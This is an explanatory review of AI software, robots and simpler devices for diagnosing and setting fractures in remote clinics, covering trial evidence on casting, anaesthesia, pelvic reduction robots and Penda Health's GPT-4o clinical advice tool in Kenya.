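Specialists may also be the wrong comparison for such a clinic, since a tool that reads X-rays less well than a radiologist could still do better than whoever reads them now. Acquah (2026), of the University of Ghana, studied junior emergency doctors because they often have to read trauma X-rays before a radiologist can.

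### What a positive result is worth

Even with a fixed sensitivity and specificity, the meaning of a result depends on how many of the patients have fractures. The chance that a positive result is correct, known as the positive predictive value, is:

sensitivity × rate / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

The rate is the share of X-rays that show a fracture. With the pooled figures from Pervez and colleagues, 1,000 X-rays would give these results:

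| | Fracture in 10% of X-rays | Fracture in 50% of X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found | 92 | 460 |
| Fractures missed | 8 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 50 |
| Positive results that are correct | 51% | 90% |
| Negative results that are correct | 99% | 92% |

A hospital that X-rays every sprain might be close to the 10% column, where about half of the alarms are false. A clinic that saves its X-rays for badly injured limbs would be closer to the 50% column, where alarms are usually right but about one in 12 patients the software clears has a fracture.

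Researchers often choose what share of their test cases are fractures. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnosis of non-displaced femoral neck fractures* tested software on 197 broken hips and 197 unbroken ones. The software missed only two fractures, but a larger share of its positive results would be wrong in a hospital where only one in ten suspected hip fractures was real.

Software can also label an X-ray "doubtful". In *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, BoneView found 91.8% of children's lower-leg fractures if doubtful results counted as fractures, and 85.9% if they did not. A hospital can send a doubtful X-ray to a radiologist, but a machine acting alone would need a rule for these cases. The safest is probably to splint the limb and refer the patient.

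### Poor X-rays, or none

Developers often leave poor X-rays out of their data. *An open source convolutional neural network*, which describes a model for wrist fractures, acknowledges that its researchers excluded X-rays with noise, artefacts or the wrong exposure. Small clinics are likely to produce more X-rays like these. A portable X-ray machine usually has a weaker beam and may need a longer exposure, which gives a patient in pain more time to move and blur the picture. The clinic also needs a second view from the side, because a wrist that has bent backwards can look nearly straight from the front. A twisted forearm can spoil both views.

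Patients who first went to a bonesetter may arrive weeks after the injury. By then new bone, called callus, has begun to blur the edges of the break, and software trained on fresh fractures may not recognise it. Even if the software identifies the fracture correctly, it may be too late for a closed reduction. NICE's experts warn that a two-week delay can let callus form in a broken wrist, which then needs a different kind of surgery. The system should therefore record when the injury happened before it plans a reduction.

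There is still little evidence from hospitals in Asia. *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (2026) used fracture X-rays from Bangladesh, but it reanalysed a public collection and did not follow new patients. *KneeFS-Net* (2026) concerns knee arthritis, not fractures, but it gives a better idea of how software performs in a new setting. A model developed on a public research collection kept most of its accuracy at one Bangladeshi hospital, but did worse on the more varied X-rays that clinics send to distant radiologists. The researchers recovered most of the loss by training the model further on local images, including a limited number that experts had graded. Fracture software could perhaps be adapted in the same way if someone paid local experts to label the X-rays.

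A clinic without an X-ray machine could use ultrasound. Bone reflects sound strongly, so its surface appears as a bright line, with a step or gap where it is fractured. A handheld probe can run on a battery, and the clinician can check the alignment again after pulling the bone into line, without radiation. Ultrasound works best on long bones just under the skin, such as those in a child's forearm. It shows fractures inside a joint poorly, and the result depends on how well the person holds the probe. Software trained on X-rays could not interpret ultrasound images, so a developer would have to build and test a separate system.

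### How far out of line is too far

Surgeons commonly consider correcting an adult's broken wrist if the joint surface tilts more than about 10 degrees towards the back of the hand, the radius (the larger forearm bone at the wrist) has shortened by more than about 3 mm, or the joint surface has a step of more than about 2 mm. A step usually needs an operation, because pulling from outside rarely closes it.

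Software could measure all of these, but the measurements alone would not determine whether a fracture needs setting. Surgeons disagree about how much deformity is acceptable, and many accept more in a frail 85-year-old than in a 30-year-old builder. An older person may benefit little from a straighter bone and still face the full risk of sedation.

The need for setting varies more among children because their bones remodel, which means a crooked bone gradually straightens as it grows. Remodelling is greatest in younger children and close to the growth plates, which are near the ends of the bones. Wrist fractures usually occur beside one of these plates. Garcia-Rueda, Bohorquez-Penaranda and colleagues (2022), in *Casting Without Reduction Versus Closed Reduction With or Without Fixation*, point out that no evidence-based limits exist for how much shortening or angulation is safe in a child.

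The best evidence comes from a British trial. In *Non-surgical casting versus surgical reduction for children*, Perry, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 750 children aged 4 to 10 with severely displaced wrist fractures to either reduction or a cast with no attempt to straighten the bone. In 44% of the children, the broken ends had lost contact completely. Nearly all the reductions were done under general anaesthesia and the rest under sedation. Surgeons also used wires or plates to hold the bone in over a quarter of the children in the reduction group.

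Parents rated how well their child could use the arm, on a scale where 50 is average and higher is better:

| Time after joining the trial | Cast only | Reduction | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 44.9 | 46.6 | −1.64 (−2.84 to −0.44) |
| 6 months | 48.2 | 48.6 | −0.47 (−1.67 to 0.73) |
| 12 months | 50.5 | 50.6 | −0.41 (−1.52 to 0.70) |

Casting formally failed the trial's test, which was to be no more than 2.5 points worse than surgery at three months, because the interval extends to 2.84. But families advising the trial had said that surgery would have to improve the score by about 5 points to be worthwhile, and the difference had almost disappeared by six months. After a year, arms in the cast-only group looked slightly more crooked to parents, though no child had needed an operation to correct the shape. Casting also saved £1,665 per child.

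All six wound infections and all five scarring problems occurred after reduction, but many presumably came from wires and plates, which a clinic would not use. Nine children broke the bone again after casting alone, compared with four after reduction. Perry and colleagues recommend trying a cast first for most children with these fractures.

A machine that treated every badly displaced fracture as a reason to sedate would therefore expose many young children to an avoidable risk. The trial doesn't justify leaving the bone alone in an adult, whose skeleton has stopped growing, and Perry and colleagues urge caution even with older children. The trial also excluded open fractures, fractures into the joint, injuries more than a week old and families without internet access. Other trials should show whether the result holds elsewhere. Garcia-Rueda and colleagues designed one in Colombia, and *Is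 casting of displaced paediatric distal forearm fractures non-inferior to reduction* (Abildgaard, Buxbom and colleagues, 2024) describes another in Denmark. The American *Distal Radius Interventions for Fracture Treatment (DRIFT) trial* compares casting with reduction under sedation, which is closer to what the machine would do.

### When the clinic should refer

*Pain Perception During the Phases of Manual Reduction* estimates that 20% of patients with fractures of the forearm near the wrist need hospital admission. These include patients with open fractures, fractures that need an operation, multiple serious injuries or other significant illnesses. For an open fracture, the clinic can cover the wound, splint the arm and give antibiotics, but a surgeon needs to clean the bone. Even a small puncture over the break can mean that the bone came through the skin and slipped back. An X-ray may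 not show this, so someone has to examine the whole limb.

A cold, white hand with no pulse is harder to deal with, because the displaced bone may be pressing on the artery. Straightening the limb can restore the blood supply, and the patient could lose the hand if the limb is left as it is for a three-hour journey. The clinic would normally try to realign the limb promptly, check the pulse again, and then send the patient to hospital whatever the result. A rule that the machine must refer every such patient without touching the limb would therefore be dangerous.

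Loss of feeling requires more judgement. Perry and colleagues note that brief tingling is common after a wrist fracture, so they did not exclude children who had it. They left clinicians to identify children with dense numbness, a threatened blood supply or skin stretched dangerously over the bone. Of the 1,227 children they screened, 12 (about 1%) had nerve or blood-vessel problems that needed urgent reduction. A machine could therefore miss every such case and still have a high average accuracy.

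### Setting a bone without sedation

The adult with the broken wrist may not need a sedative. In a haematoma block, the clinician injects local anaesthetic into the haematoma, the pool of blood that collects around a break. The clinician cleans the skin, passes a needle into the fracture, draws back a little blood to confirm the position, injects the drug and waits roughly ten minutes. A typical 10 ml of 1% lidocaine contains 100 mg, or 1.7 mg per kilogram for this patient, which is below the common maximum doses of 3 to 4.5 mg per kilogram.

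With the block, the patient stays awake, keeps breathing normally and can report a numb finger. A recent meal also matters much less than it does with sedation. *Emergency Medicine Management of Distal Radius and Ulna Fractures* reviews several studies and concludes that the block controls pain during reduction no worse than sedation does, and may shorten the hospital visit. In one of the studies, children who had the block left the emergency department 2.2 hours sooner.

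*Isolated Distal Radius Fracture Reductions in Adult Emergency Department Patients* found that the block was the most common method in a large American hospital system, where doctors were free to choose. The median fall in pain score was 3 points with the block and 4 with sedation, but patients whose fractures were not set also improved by 2. The one-point gap is weak evidence that sedation works better, because treatments were not assigned at random and patients who received sedation tended to be more urgent cases.

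Anaesthesia may need to relax the muscles as well as relieve pain, because a tense muscle can stop the bone from going back into place. In *The Best Anaesthesia for Closed Reduction of Radial Fracture*, Raeder and Sauter (2025) ask whether the choice of anaesthesia affects the success of the procedure. They write that general anaesthesia with a muscle relaxant gives the surgeon excellent conditions but is generally considered excessive for a simple case. A trial for clinics would need to measure both patients' pain and how straight their wrists were afterwards.

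The block's needle makes a path from the skin to the fracture, which could let in bacteria, but Maleitzke, Plachel and colleagues (2020), in *Haematoma block*, studied complications in patients who later had surgery and judged the method safe. Some of the drug also enters the bloodstream, and *A Hematoma Block in the Wrist for a Displaced Distal Radius Fracture* describes a patient who developed neurological symptoms afterwards. A severe reaction can cause seizures or stop the heart, so the clinic would still need resuscitation equipment and someone able to use it.

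Another option is a Bier's block, in which the clinician injects local anaesthetic into a vein and an inflated cuff keeps it in the arm. *Pain Perception During the Phases of Manual Reduction* cites a series of 1,804 patients, of whom only nine had adverse effects. But if the cuff leaks early, a large dose reaches the heart at once, so a clinic with poorly maintained equipment would probably do better with the haematoma block.

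A developer should compare any sedation machine for wrist fractures with a trained officer who gives a haematoma block, because the officer may achieve a similar result without putting the patient's breathing at risk. Local anaesthetic will not suit everyone. A frightened four-year-old may not tolerate the needle, and a haematoma block is less useful for a large dislocated joint or an injury several days old.

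### After the cast

The muscles of the forearm lie in compartments wrapped in tissue that hardly stretches. Bleeding and swelling after a fracture raise the pressure inside, and a tight cast raises it further. In compartment syndrome, the pressure becomes high enough to close the small blood vessels, and muscle and nerve can begin to die within hours. Surgeons often compare the compartment pressure with the patient's diastolic blood pressure, the lower of the two usual readings, and operate if the gap is less than 30 mmHg, as it is when the diastolic pressure is 70 and the compartment pressure is 45.

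The main warning sign of compartment syndrome is severe pain that keeps increasing despite painkillers and gets worse when someone straightens the patient's fingers. Numbness and weakness may follow. The pulse at the wrist often remains, because the pressure in a large artery is much higher than in the small vessels. A pulse oximeter on the finger could therefore show a strong pulse and 98% oxygen while the muscle is dying. Sedatives, opioids and local anaesthetic can all hide the pain, so a patient who goes home before the drugs wear off may notice nothing until they are hours from help.

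If staff suspect compartment syndrome, they should split the cast and all the padding down to the skin straight away. If the pain does not settle quickly, the patient needs a surgeon to cut open the compartment. A clinic three hours from a hospital has little time to wait for the pain to settle. It can lower the risk by using a backslab, a plaster splint that covers only part of the limb and leaves room for swelling. In the British trial, none of the 388 children who had casting alone had a recorded cast complication in the first eight weeks, and 43% of them were treated in backslabs.

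The patient should come back at once, day or night, if the pain increases or the fingers become numb, cold, pale, blue or hard to move. The clinic should arrange a check the next day, and find out before treatment whether the patient has a phone and a way to return. If not, it may be safer to keep the patient overnight.

A reduced fracture can slip inside the cast, so clinicians usually repeat the X-ray after about a week, while it may still be possible to correct the position. Software may be least reliable on these repeat X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection* reports that one tool, SmartUrgences, had a specificity of 95.5% for limbs without plaster but only 54.5% for limbs in plaster. A box around the fracture would also be little help to the officer, who already knows the bone is broken and needs to decide whether it has moved.

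## Robots that move bone

To set a fracture, the machine would have to pull the bone back into line. Surgical robots already do this for broken pelvises in some Chinese hospitals, and engineers are developing others for the thigh bone, knee and wrist. The robots that have treated patients work in operating theatres and usually hold the bone by pins or wires that a surgeon has drilled into it. A clinic would need a robot that could set a wrist through intact skin, which is in some ways harder.

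### From the scan to the pull

Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Technologies evolution in robot-assisted fracture reduction systems*, describe the usual sequence, which varies a little between systems:

1. Scan the patient. A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional picture.
2. Model the fragments. Software separates the bone from the tissue around it and makes a model of each piece.
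3. Choose the target. The software usually takes the uninjured side of the body, flips it left to right, and uses it as a template for where each piece belongs.
4. Plan the path. The shortest route may force the broken ends into each other or pull against a tight muscle, so newer planners look for the route with the least resistance.
5. Match the plan to the patient. The pieces may have shifted since the scan. Staff take new images in the operating theatre, software lines these up with the model, and cameras then follow markers on the bone.
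6. Grip the bone. The surgeon drills pins into it and clamps them to the robot.
7. Pull and move. A traction device stretches the muscles while the robot moves the fragment along the path and sensors measure the force.
8. Check the result on a new image. If it is good enough, the surgeon fixes the bone in place, often with screws.

The third step is a matter of geometry. If p₁, p₂ and so on are points on the loose fragment, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the matching points on the mirrored template, the software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that make this sum as small as possible:

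|Rp₁ + t − m₁|² + |Rp₂ + t − m₂|² + …

The robot then turns the fragment by the rotation R and slides it by the translation t. Because the method uses the patient's unbroken side as a template, it fails if both sides are broken and gives the wrong target if the two sides differed before the injury. Some researchers instead use an average shape built from many people's bones.

Force also causes errors. Kou and colleagues cite forces of up to 411 newtons during real reductions, roughly the weight of 42 kg. A pin can bend under that load, and because the cameras track the pin rather than the bone, the robot's estimate of the bone's position is then slightly wrong.

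Beijing Youth Daily's *国产骨科手术机器人破解世界难题* (2026), a profile of the Chinese manufacturer Rossum Robot, describes how surgeon and robot share the work in the company's pelvic system. The surgeon, an expert in trauma surgery, places the pins with a hand-held drill. One robotic arm holds the uninjured side of the pelvis still and another grips the injured side. The software plans the path in about three minutes, the surgeon previews and confirms it, and the robot moves the bone while the surgeon watches.

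### The pelvic trial

The best evidence for any fracture-setting robot comes from *What Is the Effect of Robot Reduction in Displaced Pelvic Fractures?*, a randomised trial that Zhao, Ge and colleagues published in March 2026. They assigned 92 adults at six major Chinese trauma centres to closed reduction by robot or by hand. Ten senior surgeons took part. A reduction counted as excellent if the bone ended up no more than 4 mm out of place, and good if it was within 10 mm.

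| | Robot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 46 | 46 |
| Excellent or good reduction | 44 (96%) | 22 (48%) |
| X-ray exposures for the surgeon (median) | 0 | 38 |
| Function score at 12 weeks, out of 100 (average) | 69 | 71 |

The difference in alignment is far too large to be due to chance, and the people who graded the images did not know which method the surgeon had used. Neither group had serious complications.

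The trial does not show how much the robotic arm contributed, because the robot group also had a three-dimensional plan, an elastic traction device and a support for the other side of the pelvis. The comparison group had closed reduction by hand, but Beijing Youth Daily reports that Chinese surgeons routinely treat these fractures with open surgery. Surgeons who can see the bone might well have done better than 48%.

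Patients may still have received radiation even though the surgeons' median was zero exposures. In *Intelligent Robot-Assisted Fracture Reduction for Pelvic Fractures*, Fan, He and colleagues report a median of 35 X-ray exposures per operation, in addition to the CT scans, for 32 consecutive patients at a hospital in Kunming. Their reductions were excellent or good in 90.6% of patients, close to the trial's figure, and none of the 30 patients they could follow had a major complication. The median operation, including fixation, took four and a half hours.

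Some of these researchers have worked closely with industry. Several members of the trial team had earlier tested a "self-designed" pelvic robot in a randomised trial of 35 patients, and *智能化骨折微创复位手术机器人系统治疗不稳定型骨盆骨折的随机对照研究*, by Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, lists Rossum Robot among their affiliations. The company now claims more than 1,000 operations in 53 leading hospitals, and says that every one achieved a closed reduction. Diao (2026), in *港中大完成香港首例机器人辅助骨盆骨折复位固定微创手术*, reports that surgeons in Hong Kong treated their first three patients with a pelvic robot that year, and that the robot's Chinese licence also covers long bones. As recently as 2023, Kou and colleagues wrote that no such robot had reached the market or clinical practice.

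### Straighter bones, similar function

Twice as many patients in the robot group had a good reduction, but function at 12 weeks was about the same in both groups. The estimated difference was 3 points in favour of manual reduction by surgeons, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 points in favour of manual reduction to 6 points in favour of the robot. These results are compatible with either a modest benefit or a modest harm from the robot.

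The gap has several possible explanations. Twelve weeks is early after a broken pelvis, and a badly aligned bone may cause a limp, pain or arthritis only years later. Function also depends on muscles, nerves, other injuries and rehabilitation, not just on alignment. Finally, the grades exaggerate small differences, because a bone 10 mm out of place counts as good and one 11 mm out does not, though few patients could feel the difference.

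Alignment on an image is a surrogate outcome, an easily measured substitute for what patients care about. The British trial in children also found a gap between alignment and function, since arms left crooked worked almost as well as straightened ones within months. A developer who reported only X-ray results would therefore not have shown that the robot helps patients. Designing a robot to produce a perfect X-ray could also make it less safe, because it may pull harder or keep the patient sedated for longer to correct the last few millimetres, which make no difference to the patient.

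### Models, cadavers and living muscle

Most fracture robots have never treated a patient. Engineers usually test them on plastic bones first, and some then move on to cadavers. That move can be unexpectedly difficult, as a team at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory found with a robot for fractures just above the knee.

*Image-Guided Surgical Robotic System for Percutaneous Reduction of Joint Fractures* (Dagnino, Georgilas and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of the system on nine cadaver legs. The surgeon moved a virtual copy of the fragments into place on a screen, and two small robots then repeated the movement on the real bone while a third machine pulled on the foot. The result was clearly acceptable in five legs, with errors of about 1 mm and 5 degrees or less, and borderline in two. The procedure failed in the other two, where the pins slipped in the robot's grip and one fragment ended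 up 12 mm out of place.

An earlier version of the robot needed about 16.5 newtons of force on plastic models. In the cadavers, the force averaged 76 newtons and peaked at 147, nearly nine times the force needed on the models. The best results came with around 35 newtons of traction on the foot. The fragments jammed with too little traction, while too much tightened the ligaments and made the joint stiffer. Moving the fragments would be harder in a living patient, because muscle contracts in response to pain.

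The average procedure took 123 minutes, but the robots spent only nine of them moving bone. Matching the images to the leg took 52 minutes, inserting pins took 33, and setting up the robots took 27. Robots that moved bone faster would therefore save very little time.

Robots for the femur are at very different stages:

| Robot | Tested on |
|---|---|
| The hip-fracture robot in *Comparison of Bone‐setting Robots and Conventional Reduction* | Patients, in a retrospective comparison |
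| The femoral shaft robot in *Robot-assisted closed reduction of femoral shaft fractures* | Patients, in a prospective controlled study |
| The part-soft robot in *一种刚柔结合骨折复位机器人的设计与分析* | A model leg, with errors of up to 1.0 mm and 0.6 degrees |
| Robossis, from Rowan University in the United States | A prototype still on its way to clinical trials, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Researchers Unveil World's First Surgical Robot For Long Bone Operations* |
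| R.ALFRED, described in CEMRR's *R.ALFRED for Autonomous Femur Fracture Reduction* (2026) | Its own movements, with no bone attached |

The hip robot comes closest to the simplicity a clinic would want. At the press of a button, it pulls the leg with a force of about 10 kg, moves it outwards by about 18 degrees, bends it by 20 and turns it inwards by 45. But the surgeon must first pass a wire through the lower end of the femur, which requires sterile conditions and anaesthesia. Although R.ALFRED's name includes the word "autonomous", it is meant to work under a surgeon's supervision, and this supervised use is still only planned.

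### Holding a wrist through the skin

Nobody appears to have tested a robot on a patient with a broken wrist or forearm. The Bristol team hopes its work will lead to systems for the ankle, but its method relies on pins.

*Development of a robot-assisted reduction and rehabilitation system for distal radius fractures* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese prototype that comes closest to a robot for the patient with the broken wrist. One gripper holds the forearm and another, on a robotic arm, holds the palm. Two small X-ray units show the wrist from the front and the side, and a doctor steers the arm with a joystick. The arm pauses if the force goes over a limit, and both the robot and the console have emergency stop buttons.

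Senior doctors tried the robot on a training model, and it held the limb and pulled as intended. It cannot press directly on the broken bone, which is half of what a clinician does in a closed reduction. The doctor still has to do that by hand and apply the cast.

Four things make this job difficult:

- The robot has no direct hold on the bone. Skin and fat slide over it, so the gripper can move without the bone following. The doctors whom Zha and colleagues surveyed wanted the pull to lengthen the wrist by only 5 to 10 mm, and a slip of 5 mm could use up most of that while the robot recorded a successful pull.
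- The limb is swollen, and a grip firm enough not to slip may injure it. Zha and colleagues argue that their gripper is harmless because it cannot exceed 140 newtons, which they give as the most a human body can withstand. This is not convincing, since the damage depends on how small an area the force presses on and for how long, and an 80-year-old's skin can tear easily.
- Nobody knows the right force in advance. The surveyed doctors suggested 40 to 50 newtons, but another published technique hangs an 8 kg weight from the arm, which is about 78. The prototype's arm has a rated load of only 50.
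- The patient may move. An awake patient with local anaesthetic can flinch, and so can one under light sedation.

The danger of a flinch depends on how the robot controls its arm. In a simple model, F = k × d, where F is the extra force on the patient, d is how far the hand has moved from where the robot wants it, and k is the arm's stiffness. Suppose the patient jerks the hand back by 10 mm. If k is 10 newtons per millimetre, the force rises by 100 newtons, but if k is 1, it rises by only 10. A soft arm is therefore safer but less precise, and R.ALFRED's designers are trying to improve this compromise with springy motors. Clinicians make the same adjustment without calculation, yielding when the patient pulls away, and they can often feel the bone slip into place.

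### A frame without a motor

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026) have already treated patients with a simpler machine, described in *Distal radius fractures reduction and immobilization using a novel device*. It is a metal frame that grips the fingers, stretches the wrist, and bends it in two directions along curved rails. It has no motor or software, so a doctor adjusts it by hand and locks it while the cast hardens. One doctor can operate it alone, whereas the usual method at the team's hospital in Nanjing takes two doctors to pull and an assistant to prepare the plaster.

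The study compared 20 people aged 65 or over treated with the frame and 20 treated by hand, all with a haematoma block and no sedation. The bone slipped within a week in two of the frame patients and seven of the others. This is promising, but if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in eight. The study also relied on old records, and doctors had chosen who got the frame.

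Some of the study's statistics are inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues report that the tilt of the joint immediately after reduction was significantly better with the frame (9.2 degrees against 6.4), with a p-value of 0.017, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 2% of the time. But applying the test they say they used to their own averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.14. The frame group also had better arm function at six months, but by one year the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

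A Cochrane review of ways to set adults' broken wrists found too little evidence to prefer any method. Mechanical traction caused less pain during the procedure than pulling by hand, but the bones ended up in similar positions.

### Casts that respond to swelling

Putting on a cast is difficult to automate for the same reasons as pulling the bone into place. The wet plaster has to fit the limb closely enough to hold the bone but leave room for swelling.

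*桡骨远端骨折智能中药夹板的概念验证研究*, a Chinese proof-of-concept study from 2026, describes a 3D-printed wrist splint. Thin sensors measure the pressure on the skin, and small motors tighten or loosen the straps as the swelling changes. In an early clinical evaluation, patients with the splint scored 91.7 on a wrist-function scale, compared with 83.2 for the others, and had slightly less pain.

A self-adjusting splint could save the hand of a patient three hours from a hospital by loosening at night, but a faulty sensor could make it tighten and cut off the blood supply while the patient slept. A cautious design would let the motors loosen the straps at any time but require a person to tighten them, although fractures would occasionally slip as a result. The splint also sends its readings to doctors over the internet, which is of little use in villages without a signal.

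### Finding a vein

A pump that gives propofol needs a needle in a vein, and placing one takes skill when the patient is cold, dehydrated or very young. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Care in Unstructured Environments* (Morales Garza, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, breaks the task into stages. Software finds the blood vessels in an image, estimates the uncertainty of that result, looks for forks in the vessel to help choose where to put the needle, and tracks the needle as it goes in. The aim is to give fluids to bleeding people when there are more casualties than rescuers.

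The estimate of certainty would be especially valuable in a clinic, because the robot should stop and alert staff if the software cannot distinguish a vein from the artery beside it. Even a correctly inserted needle can later slip out of the vein, and the sedative then collects under the skin, where it acts late and unpredictably. Injecting ketamine into a muscle avoids this problem at the start of the procedure, though access to a vein is still useful if the patient later needs fluids or other drugs.

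### Guiding a nurse's hands

Software could also leave all the physical work to a person and guide them through each step. ARPA-H, an American government agency for health research, is funding this through its PARADIGM programme, which aims to bring hospital-level care to rural counties in a mobile unit. SRI, a research institute, is building the guidance system with partners including the Mayo Clinic. A camera above the patient tracks the user's hands, and a tablet confirms each step, points out mistakes and answers spoken questions.

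So far SRI has tested it on simulated blood draws. Doctors, nurses and medical students who did not routinely draw blood completed the procedure with 97% accuracy using the software, compared with about 65% for a group without it. The figures come from SRI, the developer, which does not give the number of participants or define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of steps done correctly, and mistakes are independent, a 20-step procedure would still contain at least one mistake nearly half the time (1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%).

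This kind of guidance would suit steps that people forget, such as the oxygen step in the Kenyan pilot. It would help less with the pull, because a camera can show where the officer's thumbs are but not how hard they press. A cheap force gauge between the patient's hand and a traction frame could provide some of that information.

The officer also stays in control throughout. If the tablet fails, the officer still has both hands on the wrist and can continue or stop, whereas a failed robot may leave a sedated patient clamped in its grippers.

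### What a clinic could run

The four approaches need very different amounts of equipment:

| | Pelvic robot | Wrist robot | Hand-adjusted wrist frame | Guidance software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | CT scanner, plus X-rays in the theatre | Two built-in X-ray units | X-ray screen | Ordinary camera |
| Main equipment | Robotic arms, tracking cameras, drill, sterile pins | Robotic arm, grippers, computer, lead screens | Metal frame and finger grips | Tablet |
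| Operator | Surgeon and theatre team | Doctor with a joystick | One doctor | Nurse or other clinician |
| Tested on | Patients | Training model | Patients | Simulated blood draws |

A clinic would need an X-ray machine and steady voltage to run either robot. It would also need spare parts, someone to calibrate the arm and cameras, and somewhere to send a broken controller. Many simpler medical devices in poorer countries are already broken or unused.

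Prices are hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of treatment with their frame at about 300 yuan (roughly $40), against 30,000 to 40,000 yuan for surgery at the same hospital, but they describe these as local estimates, not a proper economic analysis. A robot's cost per patient would depend mainly on how often the clinic used it. If one cost $100,000 and lasted five years (both figures are guesses), it would add about $55 per patient at one fracture a day and $385 at one a week, before repairs.

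Mechanical devices may therefore reach small clinics first. IVA's *Resource-efficient fracture care in crisis and war* describes a Swedish system for broken legs that would let one healthcare worker align and stabilise the bone, with advice from a distant orthopaedic specialist. Its developers have tested only prototypes, but the design allows robotic adjustment to be added later. The same approach could be tried for wrists. A clinical officer would use the frame with a haematoma block and an X-ray before and after, and a motor would be added only if adjustment by hand was limiting the results.

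## Field trials of AI advice and treatment decisions

A clinical officer with a wrist frame would still have to decide whether to set the bone and how much ketamine to give. Software can advise on decisions like these. The best evidence on whether the advice helps patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o, from OpenAI, to check a clinical officer's notes during the visit. Each time the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model checks everything written so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to open. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to follow. The tool therefore has the lowest degree of authority, because it only advises.

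### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave the tool to about half of its officers, chosen at random. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The main results cover seven weeks in March and April 2025:

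| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22 to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1 to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18%) | 14 |

The two right-hand columns together imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. When the officer had the tool, the doctors still found fault with the treatment in about half of visits.

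The doctors who rated the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs rating the same visit scored only 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference than to create one, so a bigger worry is that the doctors saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490), so some of the improvement may have been in their note-taking rather than their care. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the doctors and helped to write the paper.

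In the first month, 35 to 40% of visits with officers who could see the tool's red warnings ended with one unresolved, about the same share as with officers who could not see them. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a champion for the tool in each clinic, and told officers how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who could not. A rural clinic with one officer would have no local champion or colleagues to encourage that officer to use the tool.

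Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those seen by officers with the tool, 3.8% said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of those seen by officers without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda got answers for fewer than four in ten visits.

### The randomised trial

A larger study of patients' outcomes began at Penda within days. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned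 hospital or emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The reversal probably arises because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which would skew the raw totals if patients at some clinics were sicker. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with the tool and 585 without.

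The adjusted result corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so it is also compatible with chance. The tool is unlikely to have made a large difference to patients in either direction, but a small benefit is possible.

As in the earlier study, the notes improved. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the particular treatments they examined. Among patients with a fever, officers used antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it.

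### Why patients may do no better

Most of these patients were going to recover anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and infections such as colds clear up whether or not the officer records the right diagnosis. Since 98% of patients did well, the tool could help only the remaining 2%, and several steps had to go right for it to help any of them.

Suppose treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients, and clinicians' mistakes cause a quarter of those failures. If the tool detects half of the mistakes and the clinician acts on half of the warnings, it prevents 20 × ¼ × ½ × ½ = 1.25 failures per 1,000 patients. All the fractions are guesses. In a group the size of the one in the trial, that would be about six fewer failures, and chance alone often produces a larger difference.

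Agweyu and colleagues examined 1,000 red warnings and found that officers fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and disregarded 232. Advice can also be correct but impossible to follow. Some officers in the earlier study asked for recommendations that accounted for which drugs were available locally, and Penda had to stop the tool from requesting tests that its clinics did not offer. Penda's clinics have their own laboratories and pharmacies, so the problem would be worse in a clinic that has run out of ketamine.

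Patients' reports can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere when the reviewing doctors considered their medicines inappropriate, compared with 12.3% when the doctors considered them appropriate. Patients who leave with an unnecessary antibiotic may feel better looked after.

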